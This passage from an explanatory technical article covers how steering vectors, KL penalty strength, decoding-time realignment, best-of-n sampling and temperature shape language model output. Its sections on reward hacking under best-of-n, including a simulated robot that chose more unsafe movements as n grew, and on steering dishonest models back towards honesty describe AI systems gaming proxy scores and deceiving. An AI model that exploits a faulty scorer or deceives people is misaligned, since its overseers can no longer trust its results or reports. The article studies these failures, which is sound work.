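where "positive" and "negative" are a token's typical probabilities in the two sets of contexts behind the vector. The formula closely resembles guidance, which multiplies the prompted probability by (prompted / unprompted)^s. The main difference is where the ratio comes from. Guidance calculates it afresh for the current prompt at every token, while steering reuses a ratio from other texts.

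Suppose a steered maths tutor can begin its reply with "The", "Try" or "What". "The" is equally common in guiding replies and in solutions, but "Try" is 2.7 times as common in guiding replies as in solutions, and "What" is 7.4 times as common.

| α | "The" | "Try" | "What" | "Try" or "What" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
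| 4 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The chance of a guiding reply keeps rising as the coefficient increases. Although "Try" is a good way to begin such a reply, it becomes more likely and then less, because "What" has a higher ratio and eventually displaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token's probability rises and then falls in this way, and that words unrelated to the trait reach their peak before related words do. Between those peaks there may be a useful range, where the trait is already common and the model still has a choice of words. The peaks move with the context, which helps explain why one coefficient doesn't suit every prompt.

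The theory also predicts that, when α is near zero, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text rises with the square of α, so doubling a small coefficient quadruples the added error. The bell curves in the discussion of guidance had the same property. How fast the error rises depends on how much the ratios vary between the tokens the model would otherwise use, so a vector that treats most ordinary words alike adds little error.

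Full-sized models have many more steps after the steered layer, including some that rescale the activations. If α is large enough, the added vector outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt, so prediction error stops rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on 11 models and 12 traits or topics. When they steered towards joy at α = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the prompt.

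In most of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' tests, the share of replies showing the trait rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off as the coefficient increased, whereas Bas and Novak saw it fall again. The two results are probably compatible, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory concerns the next token, while Bas and Novak's judge assessed whole replies. A reply that repeats one joyful word forty times may not count as joyful. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found exceptions in which punctuation marks displaced trait-related words.

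The steering coefficient is therefore harder to interpret than the guidance scale. A larger w in the mixing formula always increases the average log ratio, whereas a larger steering coefficient may weaken the trait. The effect of a coefficient of 5 with one combination of vector, layer and model is also almost useless for predicting its effect with another. But steering takes very little extra compute, because it adds one vector to the activations and needs no second pass through the model.

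### Steering compared with prompting

Asking for a trait in the prompt takes even less effort. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be humorous" into changes to several features. They combined 14 requests with 171 MMLU questions and asked two Llama models to reason before answering. A language model rated the behaviour and coherence of each response on five-point scales.

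| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger one. The loss varied widely between requests. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8 per cent when the request was to be concise and 32.2 per cent when it was to be humorous. A request to be educational and accessible, which a tutoring company might well want, reduced it to 24.7 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options. Some responses were marked wrong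 because they gave no recognisable answer.

These results are good evidence against using Auto Steer at its default strength on factual questions. They are weaker evidence against steering in general, because Sprejer and colleagues tested only that strength, and a lower one might have kept much of the effect with less damage. The prompt preserved accuracy, but it was also a mild intervention. On the 70B model it raised the average behaviour score by only 0.02, partly because exam answers are already professional and analytical without such a prompt. On the 8B model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer improved all three scores compared with Auto Steer alone, so the default alone was not the best available trade-off.

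Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on more kinds of behaviour. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. Steering scored lower than prompting on public figures (51.4 against 89.1) and on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). Their explanation is that a vector can shift a general disposition but doesn't call up the facts needed to impersonate a particular person. That fits the public figures well, but in their tests at different coefficients, stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits, so the ranking of these behaviours isn't settled. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

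### Reducing the damage

Plain steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that already have the trait. Herbster and colleagues avoid this by first measuring how far each activation lies along the steering direction. A simple classifier sets a boundary between activations with and without the trait, and the software steers only those on the side without it. One of their two methods moves these activations to a target point typical of the trait. The other reflects them across the boundary, so those farthest from it move the most.

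Suppose the boundary is at 0, honest responses average 2, and dishonest responses average −2. The table shows where the mirror method would put three tokens at α = 1.

| Starting position | Plain steering, α = 1 | Target at 2 | Mirror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| −0.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Plain steering pushes the third token, which needed no correction, far beyond the range typical of honest text. The mirror method barely moves the second token and does not change the third.

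Herbster and colleagues tested all three methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. At well-chosen settings, each method restored much of the lost honesty or compassion, and Llama's replies to single questions stayed coherent. Plain steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, while the mirror method preserved them best. Plain steering also made the model repeat itself the most in conversations of five to ten turns. Selective steering depends on an accurate boundary. The target method lost some ability when steering Llama towards honesty because activations for neutral text fell close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

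Another approach is to steer only briefly. A language model uses the activations of earlier tokens to generate each new one, so changing the activations of the prompt's last token can affect the rest of the reply. Early words also shape later ones: a reply that begins with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal. Zhu and Zhu prove that, in one part of one layer and with everything else held fixed, changing a single token's activations can reproduce the effect of adding a word to the prompt, but they don't prove this for a whole model.

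Experiments on four models and five tasks compared steering throughout the reply with steering only one or five tokens, starting from the last token of the prompt. The short interventions often kept much of the control and preserved more of the model's general ability. They also affected the format of final answers after long mathematical reasoning. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one but preserved less ability.

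Steering fewer tokens usually requires a higher strength. Zhu and Zhu derive an approximate conversion from the attention each token receives. If one token receives a fifth of the attention that a group of tokens receives, steering it alone requires a strength of about 0.5 to match the effect of steering the whole group at 0.1. The conversion applies to the effect inside one part of the model, so the best strength for the finished reply may differ.

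The comparison may also make short interventions look better than they are. Zhu and Zhu chose each strength from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical activation length. If the useful range for continuous steering is narrow, as it was for the Eiffel Tower feature, it could fall between two of those values.

Steering strength can also change during a reply. In one method that Zhu and Zhu tested, a classifier estimates how strongly the current activation already shows the trait, and the coefficient is 12 × (1 − that estimate), so it falls from 9 at an estimate of 0.25 to 1.2 at 0.9. Another method compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering and steers more when the difference is large, which requires extra runs of the model. Simpler schedules start with strong steering and gradually reduce it. In several tasks these methods gave more control than a short intervention, but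 none consistently improved both control and ability.

Luo and colleagues repair activations after steering them. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations so that it learned what normal ones look like. After adding the steering vector, they mix in random noise and use the diffusion model to remove it over 20 steps. The result is close to the steered activation but more like those the language model normally produces. This improved the balance between expressing the intended trait and keeping the text fluent, both for 500 randomly chosen features and for three personality traits. It helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation.

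In a matched comparison on an "evil" persona, the repair allowed a coefficient of 3 instead of 2 at the same fluency, but that fluency was only 34 out of 100. The repair also requires much more computation. For Llama 8B, the diffusion model has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it 20 times for each steered token takes several times as much computation as running the language model itself. The repair also adds another setting, the amount of noise. More noise corrects the activation more thoroughly but preserves less of the steering.

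### When steering is worth using

Developers who can get the behaviour they want by prompting have little reason to steer the model. Steering is most justified when prompting is unreliable or someone else controls the prompt.

A prompt can be unreliable because it conflicts with what the model usually does. Zhu and Zhu asked models for mathematical answers either in a box, which models tend to use anyway, or in plain text. Prompting worked well for the box, but steering was better at producing plain text. Prompting also worked well for sentiment and politeness, while steering was better at making models refuse harmful requests.

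Herbster and colleagues provide the best evidence for steering when someone else controls the prompt. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the two selective methods raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 per cent to 81.2 and 75.5. A copy of Llama had become less honest after training on risky financial advice, and the same vector raised its score from 46.2 per cent to 79.4 and 74.6, above the original model's 56.3 per cent without steering. In a game that rewards deception, steering the impostors towards honesty increased their opponents' win rate from 49 per cent to as much as 95.

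Herbster and colleagues blame much of steering's poor record on badly made vectors and badly chosen layers, and their results make that plausible for honesty. But their main experiment aimed only to bring a model with a hostile system prompt back to the level of the same model with an honest one, so it doesn't show that steering beats a good prompt. The developer of the maths tutor should therefore start with a clear instruction. Steering would be worth trying if pupils kept talking the tutor out of its guiding questions, as long as the tutor's maths stayed accurate.

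## KL strength and how far alignment training moves a model

Unlike the guidance scale and the steering coefficient, the KL penalty applies during training. A company chooses the penalty's strength before alignment training, and nobody who runs the finished model can change it directly. They can adjust KL strength at runtime only through methods that imitate its effect while the model generates an output. Decoding-time realignment does this by mixing the finished model with an earlier version of itself, and best-of-n sampling does it by generating several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one.

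### What the penalty does during training

Alignment training usually starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by copying example replies. This is the reference model. People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any reply a score. Training then adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Left unchecked, the model can drift towards odd replies that score well, and lose its coherence on the way. To limit the drift, training maximises

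average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β is the KL strength. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small β lets it go further in pursuit of reward. Some newer methods learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model, but β plays the same role in them.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

aligned probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

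Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model scores a guiding question from the maths tutor 0.1 higher than a full solution. Training then multiplies the odds of the question against the solution by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. If the reference model gives the two replies equally often, the aligned model gives the question 73 per cent of the time. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the multiplier to 7.4 and the question's share to 88 per cent.

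### Changing the strength afterwards

Decoding-time realignment, the method of Liu and colleagues, gets from the first of those results to the second without retraining. Dividing β by a number λ changes the multiplier from exp(reward / β) to exp(λ × reward / β), which is the old multiplier raised to the power λ. The old multiplier is also the ratio of the aligned probability to the reference probability, apart from a constant that cancels out. Therefore

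realigned probability ∝ reference × (aligned / reference)^λ

This is the mixing formula with w = λ. In the example, λ = 1 gives the factor of 2.7 and λ = 2 gives 7.4. The software no longer needs the reward model, because the ratio between the two language models already reflects its scores. In practice, the software adds λ times the aligned model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, then converts the result to probabilities.

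The formula is exact for whole replies from ideally trained models, but only approximate when applied token by token, because the right probability for an opening word depends on every reply that could follow it. Suppose half the reference model's replies begin with "Try" and half with "What". Every "Try" reply has a multiplier of 2, while half the "What" replies have a multiplier of 1 and the other half 3. Both openings average 2, so the aligned model also uses them equally. At λ = 2 the multipliers are squared, so "Try" replies have 4 and "What" replies average 5, and an exact method would open with "What" 56 per cent of the time. The token-by-token method leaves the split at 50 per cent because the two models give the opening words the same probabilities. This kind of error disappears at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the method returns one of the original models.

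### How well realignment matches retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training models at other values of β and comparing them with realigned ones. In the simplest test, the reward depended only on whether a summary had the right length. Realigned and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries with a similar range of lengths. Summary quality fell as the length reward rose, which is unsurprising, since a model could earn the full reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right length.

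A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. The test started from β = 0.1 and varied λ from 0.5 to 10, with another language model judging the summaries of 1,000 posts. Summaries generated at some λ values above 1 beat those from the original model, and retraining confirmed that the original β had been too strict. Realigned and retrained models had mostly similar win rates, even at high λ. However, the gap between them widened as λ rose on a second measure, which was whether each model gave higher probability to the summaries people preferred.

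Developers can also use realignment to choose a stricter penalty. For Zephyr-7b, a small open-weight chat model trained at β = 0.1, conversation scores peaked near λ = 1 but were almost as good at 0.5, so the team retrained the model at β = 0.2. The retrained model averaged 7.23 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the reference model's ability in maths. Using λ to find a promising β and then retraining once seems to be the method's most dependable use, because errors in the approximation don't carry over into the final model.

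*DeRaDiff* applies the same mixing to image generators at each denoising step. When both models add the same amount of noise, the new step is a weighted average of the two models' steps. *DeRaDiff* tests this by aligning Stable Diffusion XL at six strengths, from β = 500 to β = 10,000, and using each model to imitate the others. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error was below 0.5 per cent on three automatic scores of image quality and fit to the prompt.

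That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the scores hardly changed with β. The retrained models' PickScores, for example, ranged only from 0.2273 to 0.2314. The average error on PickScore was about a quarter of its standard deviation, which is small but not negligible. The method was less accurate when λ was well above 1. Imitating β = 500 with a model trained at β = 2,000 requires λ = 4, which gave a PickScore error of 1.3 per cent.

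Going the other way was more useful. The model trained at β = 500 had drifted into images that scored well but looked wrong, and setting λ = 0.25 recovered much of the detail and style of the model trained at β = 2,000. Each alignment run took about 336 GPU-hours, so replacing a search over five strengths with a single run would cut training compute by about 80 per cent.

This approach requires less training, but running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each reply. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains one model to imitate the mixture, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to build the control into a single model without retraining or distillation.

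Realignment also requires access to both models. Some open-weight families, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, include versions from before and after alignment training, so anyone with enough memory can mix them. With a hosted model, the provider would have to run both versions and add a λ setting to its interface.

### What λ strengthens and weakens

Adherence here means closeness to the trained reward, not to the user's prompt. If the maths tutor's reward model gave higher scores to long, encouraging replies, setting λ = 2 would make replies longer and more encouraging, even for a pupil who asked for a short answer. Instruction-following would improve only to the extent that alignment training had rewarded it.

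Liu and colleagues show this with a model they trained to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 it invented points, and at λ = 2 it kept to the original arguments. At λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. Copying avoids adding points, but it doesn't follow the instruction to write natural prose.

Lowering λ has the opposite problem. Much of a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from alignment training, so it is part of the difference between the two models, and lowering λ shrinks that whole difference. In Liu and colleagues' fake credit card example, Zephyr at λ = 1/6 disapproved of crime but still offered a general overview of the process. A developer might lower λ for a good reason, such as recovering some ability in maths, but can't do so without also weakening the refusals.

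### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler way to move a model's output towards higher reward is to generate n replies to the same prompt, score them all with a reward model and return the best. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls this perhaps the most widely used method of aligning a model at inference time (when it runs). Generation takes n times as much compute, but the method works without access to logits or a reference model, so a developer can use it with a hosted service that returns only text.

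The setting n controls how far the output moves from the model that generates the candidates. At n = 16, the highest-scoring replies become 16 times as likely as before, while a reply of median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely, because it would have to beat 15 others. Overall, the KL divergence from the original model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.6 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.2 for n = 512. Each doubling of n eventually adds about 0.7, so moving the output further soon becomes expensive. At n = 1, the output is that of the original model. If that model is already aligned, lowering n does not remove its trained refusals in the way that lowering λ does.

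Soft best-of-n adds a second setting, which this section calls sharpness. The software draws one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(sharpness × score). Every candidate is equally likely at zero sharpness, and the software always picks the highest-scoring one when sharpness is very high. With enough candidates, this approximates the ideal aligned distribution for β = 1/sharpness, so setting the sharpness also sets a KL strength at runtime.

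### Why more reward is not always better

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and its scores contain mistakes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of these mistakes to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many replies is often one the reward model overrated. Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

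The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale required, so a large reward model stood in for people and supplied the "true" scores. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the team then optimised language models against the smaller ones. True quality rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, it closely followed

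true quality gained = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. After fitting the formula to data up to n = 1,000, the team used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 16, for example, the formula would put the point where the whole gain is lost at about n = 4,200.

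Random errors in the scores don't fully explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, selecting for high scores favors some replies that scored well by luck, but true quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest scores. That is plausible because unusual replies can score highly, and the reward model was trained on few examples like them.

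The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard in these experiments than its purpose suggests. In reinforcement learning, a stronger penalty made true quality level off sooner but did not improve the quality reached at a given KL divergence. Stopping training early had much the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a safe limit for one method doesn't apply to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, and a curve of the same shape fits their results.

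With more preference data, training can safely move a model further, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model, the maximum gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, so the data supports about twice the KL divergence but only about 1.4 times the gain.

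Their experiments covered that range of data and values of n up to 8,192, again with a large reward model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, the square-root formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root fit significantly better for two larger reward models. Both formulas imply diminishing returns, but neither gives the right n for a particular model, which has to be found by testing.

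### Choosing n and limiting the damage

Khalaf and colleagues make that testing easier by proving that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as n rises. If quality rises and then falls, the peak is the "hacking threshold", and a simple search can find it. Soft best-of-n works best at the sharpness where a higher score no longer goes with higher quality among the selected replies.

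Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point from a sample of replies that have both a reward score and a true-quality score. In an artificial test where the reward model was wrong only about its top 5 per cent of replies, a well-chosen sharpness still gave 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. True scores are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as judge, but these are proxies too. For the maths tutor, a few hundred replies graded by teachers would be better evidence.

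Accuracy can fall a long way when n is too large. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave Llama 3.2 3B school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard), with up to 512 candidates per question. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, and treated larger prediction errors as a sign that an answer was more unusual. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best n, then at n = 512.

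| Test | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K, the only test whose questions the small network had trained on. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This suggests that the reward model was unreliable on those tests and that changing n would not have fixed it.

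Another option is to adjust how much the selection relies on the reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) puts one weight on the original model's probabilities and another on each source of reward, then fits the weights to 200 questions with known answers. In a test with an artificial reward of adjustable accuracy, the method relied heavily on the reward when it was accurate and fell back on the original model when it was poor. On GSM8K, with four small language models scoring the candidates, the fitted weights raised Gemma 3 1B's accuracy from 43.7 to 62.8 per cent, compared with 59.4 for the best version of best-of-n. Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, rose from 81.5 to 84.3 per cent, which ordinary best-of-n matched.

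Reward hacking can also make a system less safe. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot whose control model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences at a time. A second simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into this second simulator, such as an arm that responded too strongly to commands.

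Across all 60 tasks, raising n from 1 to 75 still slightly increased the share of runs the robot completed safely, from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent when the simulator was accurate. But results got worse in some cases. In one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, raising n from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent and increased safety violations from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because the effect was strong there, and each of its figures is based on only 50 runs.

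A safety filter would not have solved the problem. When the software rejected every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe movements it chose still rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. The filter missed more because a larger pool contained more dangerous movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

Soft selection helped modestly with the over-responsive arm at n = 75, raising safe completion across all tasks from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent and cutting violations from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent. After the weights on safety and progress were refitted, safe completion in the tasks with human hands rose from 80 to 86 per cent between n = 30 and n = 75 instead of declining. The same approach made both measures worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly, so choosing the right correction requires knowing what kind of error the scoring system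 makes.

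## Sampling temperature

Best-of-n sampling only works if the candidate replies differ, and temperature has a large influence on how much they do. The software applies the temperature when it turns the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, into probabilities. It uses the softmax formula:

probability of a token = exp(its logit / T) ÷ sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

The name "temperature" comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The table shows the formula applied to three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

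| T | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

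### Small risks in long outputs

Temperature affects the choice of every token, so a small change in the odds for each one can have a large effect on a long reply. Suppose each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of spoiling the reply, for example with a wrong digit in a calculation. The chance that a 1,000-token reply contains at least one such token is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. At 0.5 per cent per token, it is over 99 per cent.

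A modest rise in temperature can make bad tokens several times more likely. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the bad one has a probability of 0.1 per cent at T = 1. Its probability rises to about 0.5 per cent at T = 1.3 and falls to 0.005 per cent at T = 0.7. At that lower rate, about 5 per cent of 1,000-token replies would contain a bad token. The increase with temperature is steeper when the probability is split among many bad tokens. If a hundred equally likely bad tokens have a combined probability of 0.1 per cent at T = 1, their combined probability is about 1.4 per cent at T = 1.3.

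This calculation assumes that any bad token ruins the answer. That is too pessimistic for models that reason at length before answering, because they sometimes correct a mistake a few lines later.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation limits these risks by removing unlikely tokens before the draw and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when probability is spread more widely. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the T = 1 row of the table, k = 2 and p = 0.9 both remove the third token. A min-p of 0.1 keeps it, because its probability is above the cut-off of 0.067, a tenth of the top token's 0.67.

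Top-p gives little protection at extreme temperatures, because unlikely tokens gain so much probability that top-p has to include many of them. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using top-p scored 74 per cent on a reasoning test at T = 1 and zero at T = 10. The paper's own method, whose cut-off doesn't depend on temperature, still scored 73.6 per cent at T = 10. Few people would run a product at that temperature.

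Researchers disagree about how much min-p helps. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced it, reported better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures, and said human ratings confirmed this. That paper had pooled the ratings from all settings into one test. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalysed them with 12 separate tests, comparing min-p with two alternatives on two measures at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, before any correction for multiple tests. If min-p made no difference, fewer than one of the 12 tests would be expected to reach significance by chance, so the five results suggest that it helps in some settings, but they don't support the original claim that it consistently does better.

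### Does a low temperature make a model more obedient?

A low temperature makes a model's most likely replies even more likely, whether or not they follow its instructions. In the earlier maths tutor example, if the tutor's most likely reply is the full solution, a low temperature makes it break its instruction more often. The common description of low temperatures as obedient and high ones as creative can therefore be misleading.

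Results from two papers fit this account. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models followed instructions best at intermediate temperatures, not at zero. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on generating molecules that met a chemical constraint, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Diversity rose with temperature across the whole range, while the share of molecules that met the constraint rose slightly up to about 1.0, then fell at 1.25 and 1.5. A developer who set the temperature below 1.0 to be safe would therefore have got less diverse molecules and slightly fewer that met the constraint.

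### Accuracy

Temperature usually has little effect on average accuracy between 0 and 1. An early study by Renze and Guven tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no significant difference within that range. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that models struggled with maths and code at 1.5 but still did fairly well on open-ended requests.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models as agents that take a series of actions to answer a question. Each model attempted 20 questions five times at each temperature.

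| Model | Accuracy at T = 0, 0.3, 0.7 | Different action sequences per five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82%, 83%, 82% | 2.3, 2.1, 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85%, 87%, 85% | 1.0, 1.6, 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85%, 87%, 87% | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75%, 76%, 75% | 1.0, 2.0, 2.2 |

The agents took more varied routes at higher temperatures, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Gemini's first results at 0.7 hardly varied because the service did not fully apply the temperature until the researchers also set top-p below 1. If changing the temperature seems to have no effect, the service may not be fully applying it, which is worth checking first.

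Larger tests of factual recall also show that temperature has little effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put 1,094 questions to four recent open-weight models at T = 0 and T = 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests for invented facts in conversations, found a negligible effect too, though it could not vary the temperature of GPT models.

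*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level maths problems with two styles of prompt. With reasoning switched on, accuracy was between 54 and 56 per cent at all four temperatures tested, from 0 to 1. Without reasoning, it fell from 9 per cent at T = 0 to 4 per cent at T = 1. Salah and Muneer conclude that reasoning multiplies accuracy by 6 at T = 0 and by 14 at T = 1, but the larger figure depends on a drop from seven correct answers to three, out of 78, when reasoning was off. They also recommend temperatures of 0.4 to 0.7 with a plain prompt, which solved 23 problems compared with 21 at T = 0. With one answer per problem, that difference is too small to justify a recommendation.

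Some models are more sensitive to temperature than others. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on mechanical engineering tasks. The score of the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 fell from 54 per cent at T = 0 to 42 per cent at T = 1, while those of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. Factual work sometimes benefits from a temperature above zero. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and 40 per cent of them were most accurate above zero. For most models, a higher temperature could also reduce fabricated answers. The gains were modest compared with those from choosing a better model.

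#### Why averages hide the effect

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) helps explain why average scores stay flat as temperature changes. The researchers tested four open-weight models on coding, maths and social reasoning, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question had a single best temperature. When greedy decoding solved a question, accuracy started at 100 per cent and fell as the temperature rose. When greedy decoding failed, accuracy started at zero, rose to a peak and then fell. A benchmark contains both kinds of question, so gains on some can cancel out losses on others.

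The difference matters most when a developer can generate several answers and check them, such as by running code against tests. If greedy decoding gets a question wrong, repeating it will rarely help, but if sampling at T = 1 answers the same question correctly 5 per cent of the time, 20 attempts have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one correct answer.

The best temperature differs between questions, so mixing several temperatures can work better than using one. Orly and colleagues calculated the ideal mix and found that it beat any fixed temperature by about 10 per cent for at least some numbers of attempts. But choosing one temperature to suit the number of attempts recovered much of that gain. With 20 attempts, very easy questions get solved at almost any sensible temperature and very hard ones almost never get solved, so the choice depends mainly on the questions in between,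 which tend to have overlapping ranges of good temperatures.

The effect of temperature also depends on how a model was trained. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning often did better on maths at higher temperatures, while models trained to make their predictions more concentrated did worse.

### Creativity

A higher temperature makes outputs more varied, but variety is only part of creativity. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) analysed stories written at different temperatures and found that higher temperatures were weakly associated with novelty and more strongly with incoherence. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no clear link between temperature and convergent creativity, or how well ideas suit the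 task.

*XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) offers a convincing reason. At many points in a story, the model gives several good continuations a substantial probability but strongly favours the most conventional one. Raising the temperature makes the others more likely, but it also adds randomness where only one token makes sense. When at least two tokens exceed a probability threshold, the paper's method, Exclude Top Choices, removes all of them except the least likely, either every time or in a chosen share of cases. If the threshold is 0.1 and the tutor's next word could be "What" (0.5), "Which" (0.3) or "How" (0.12), the method removes "What" and "Which" and keeps "How".

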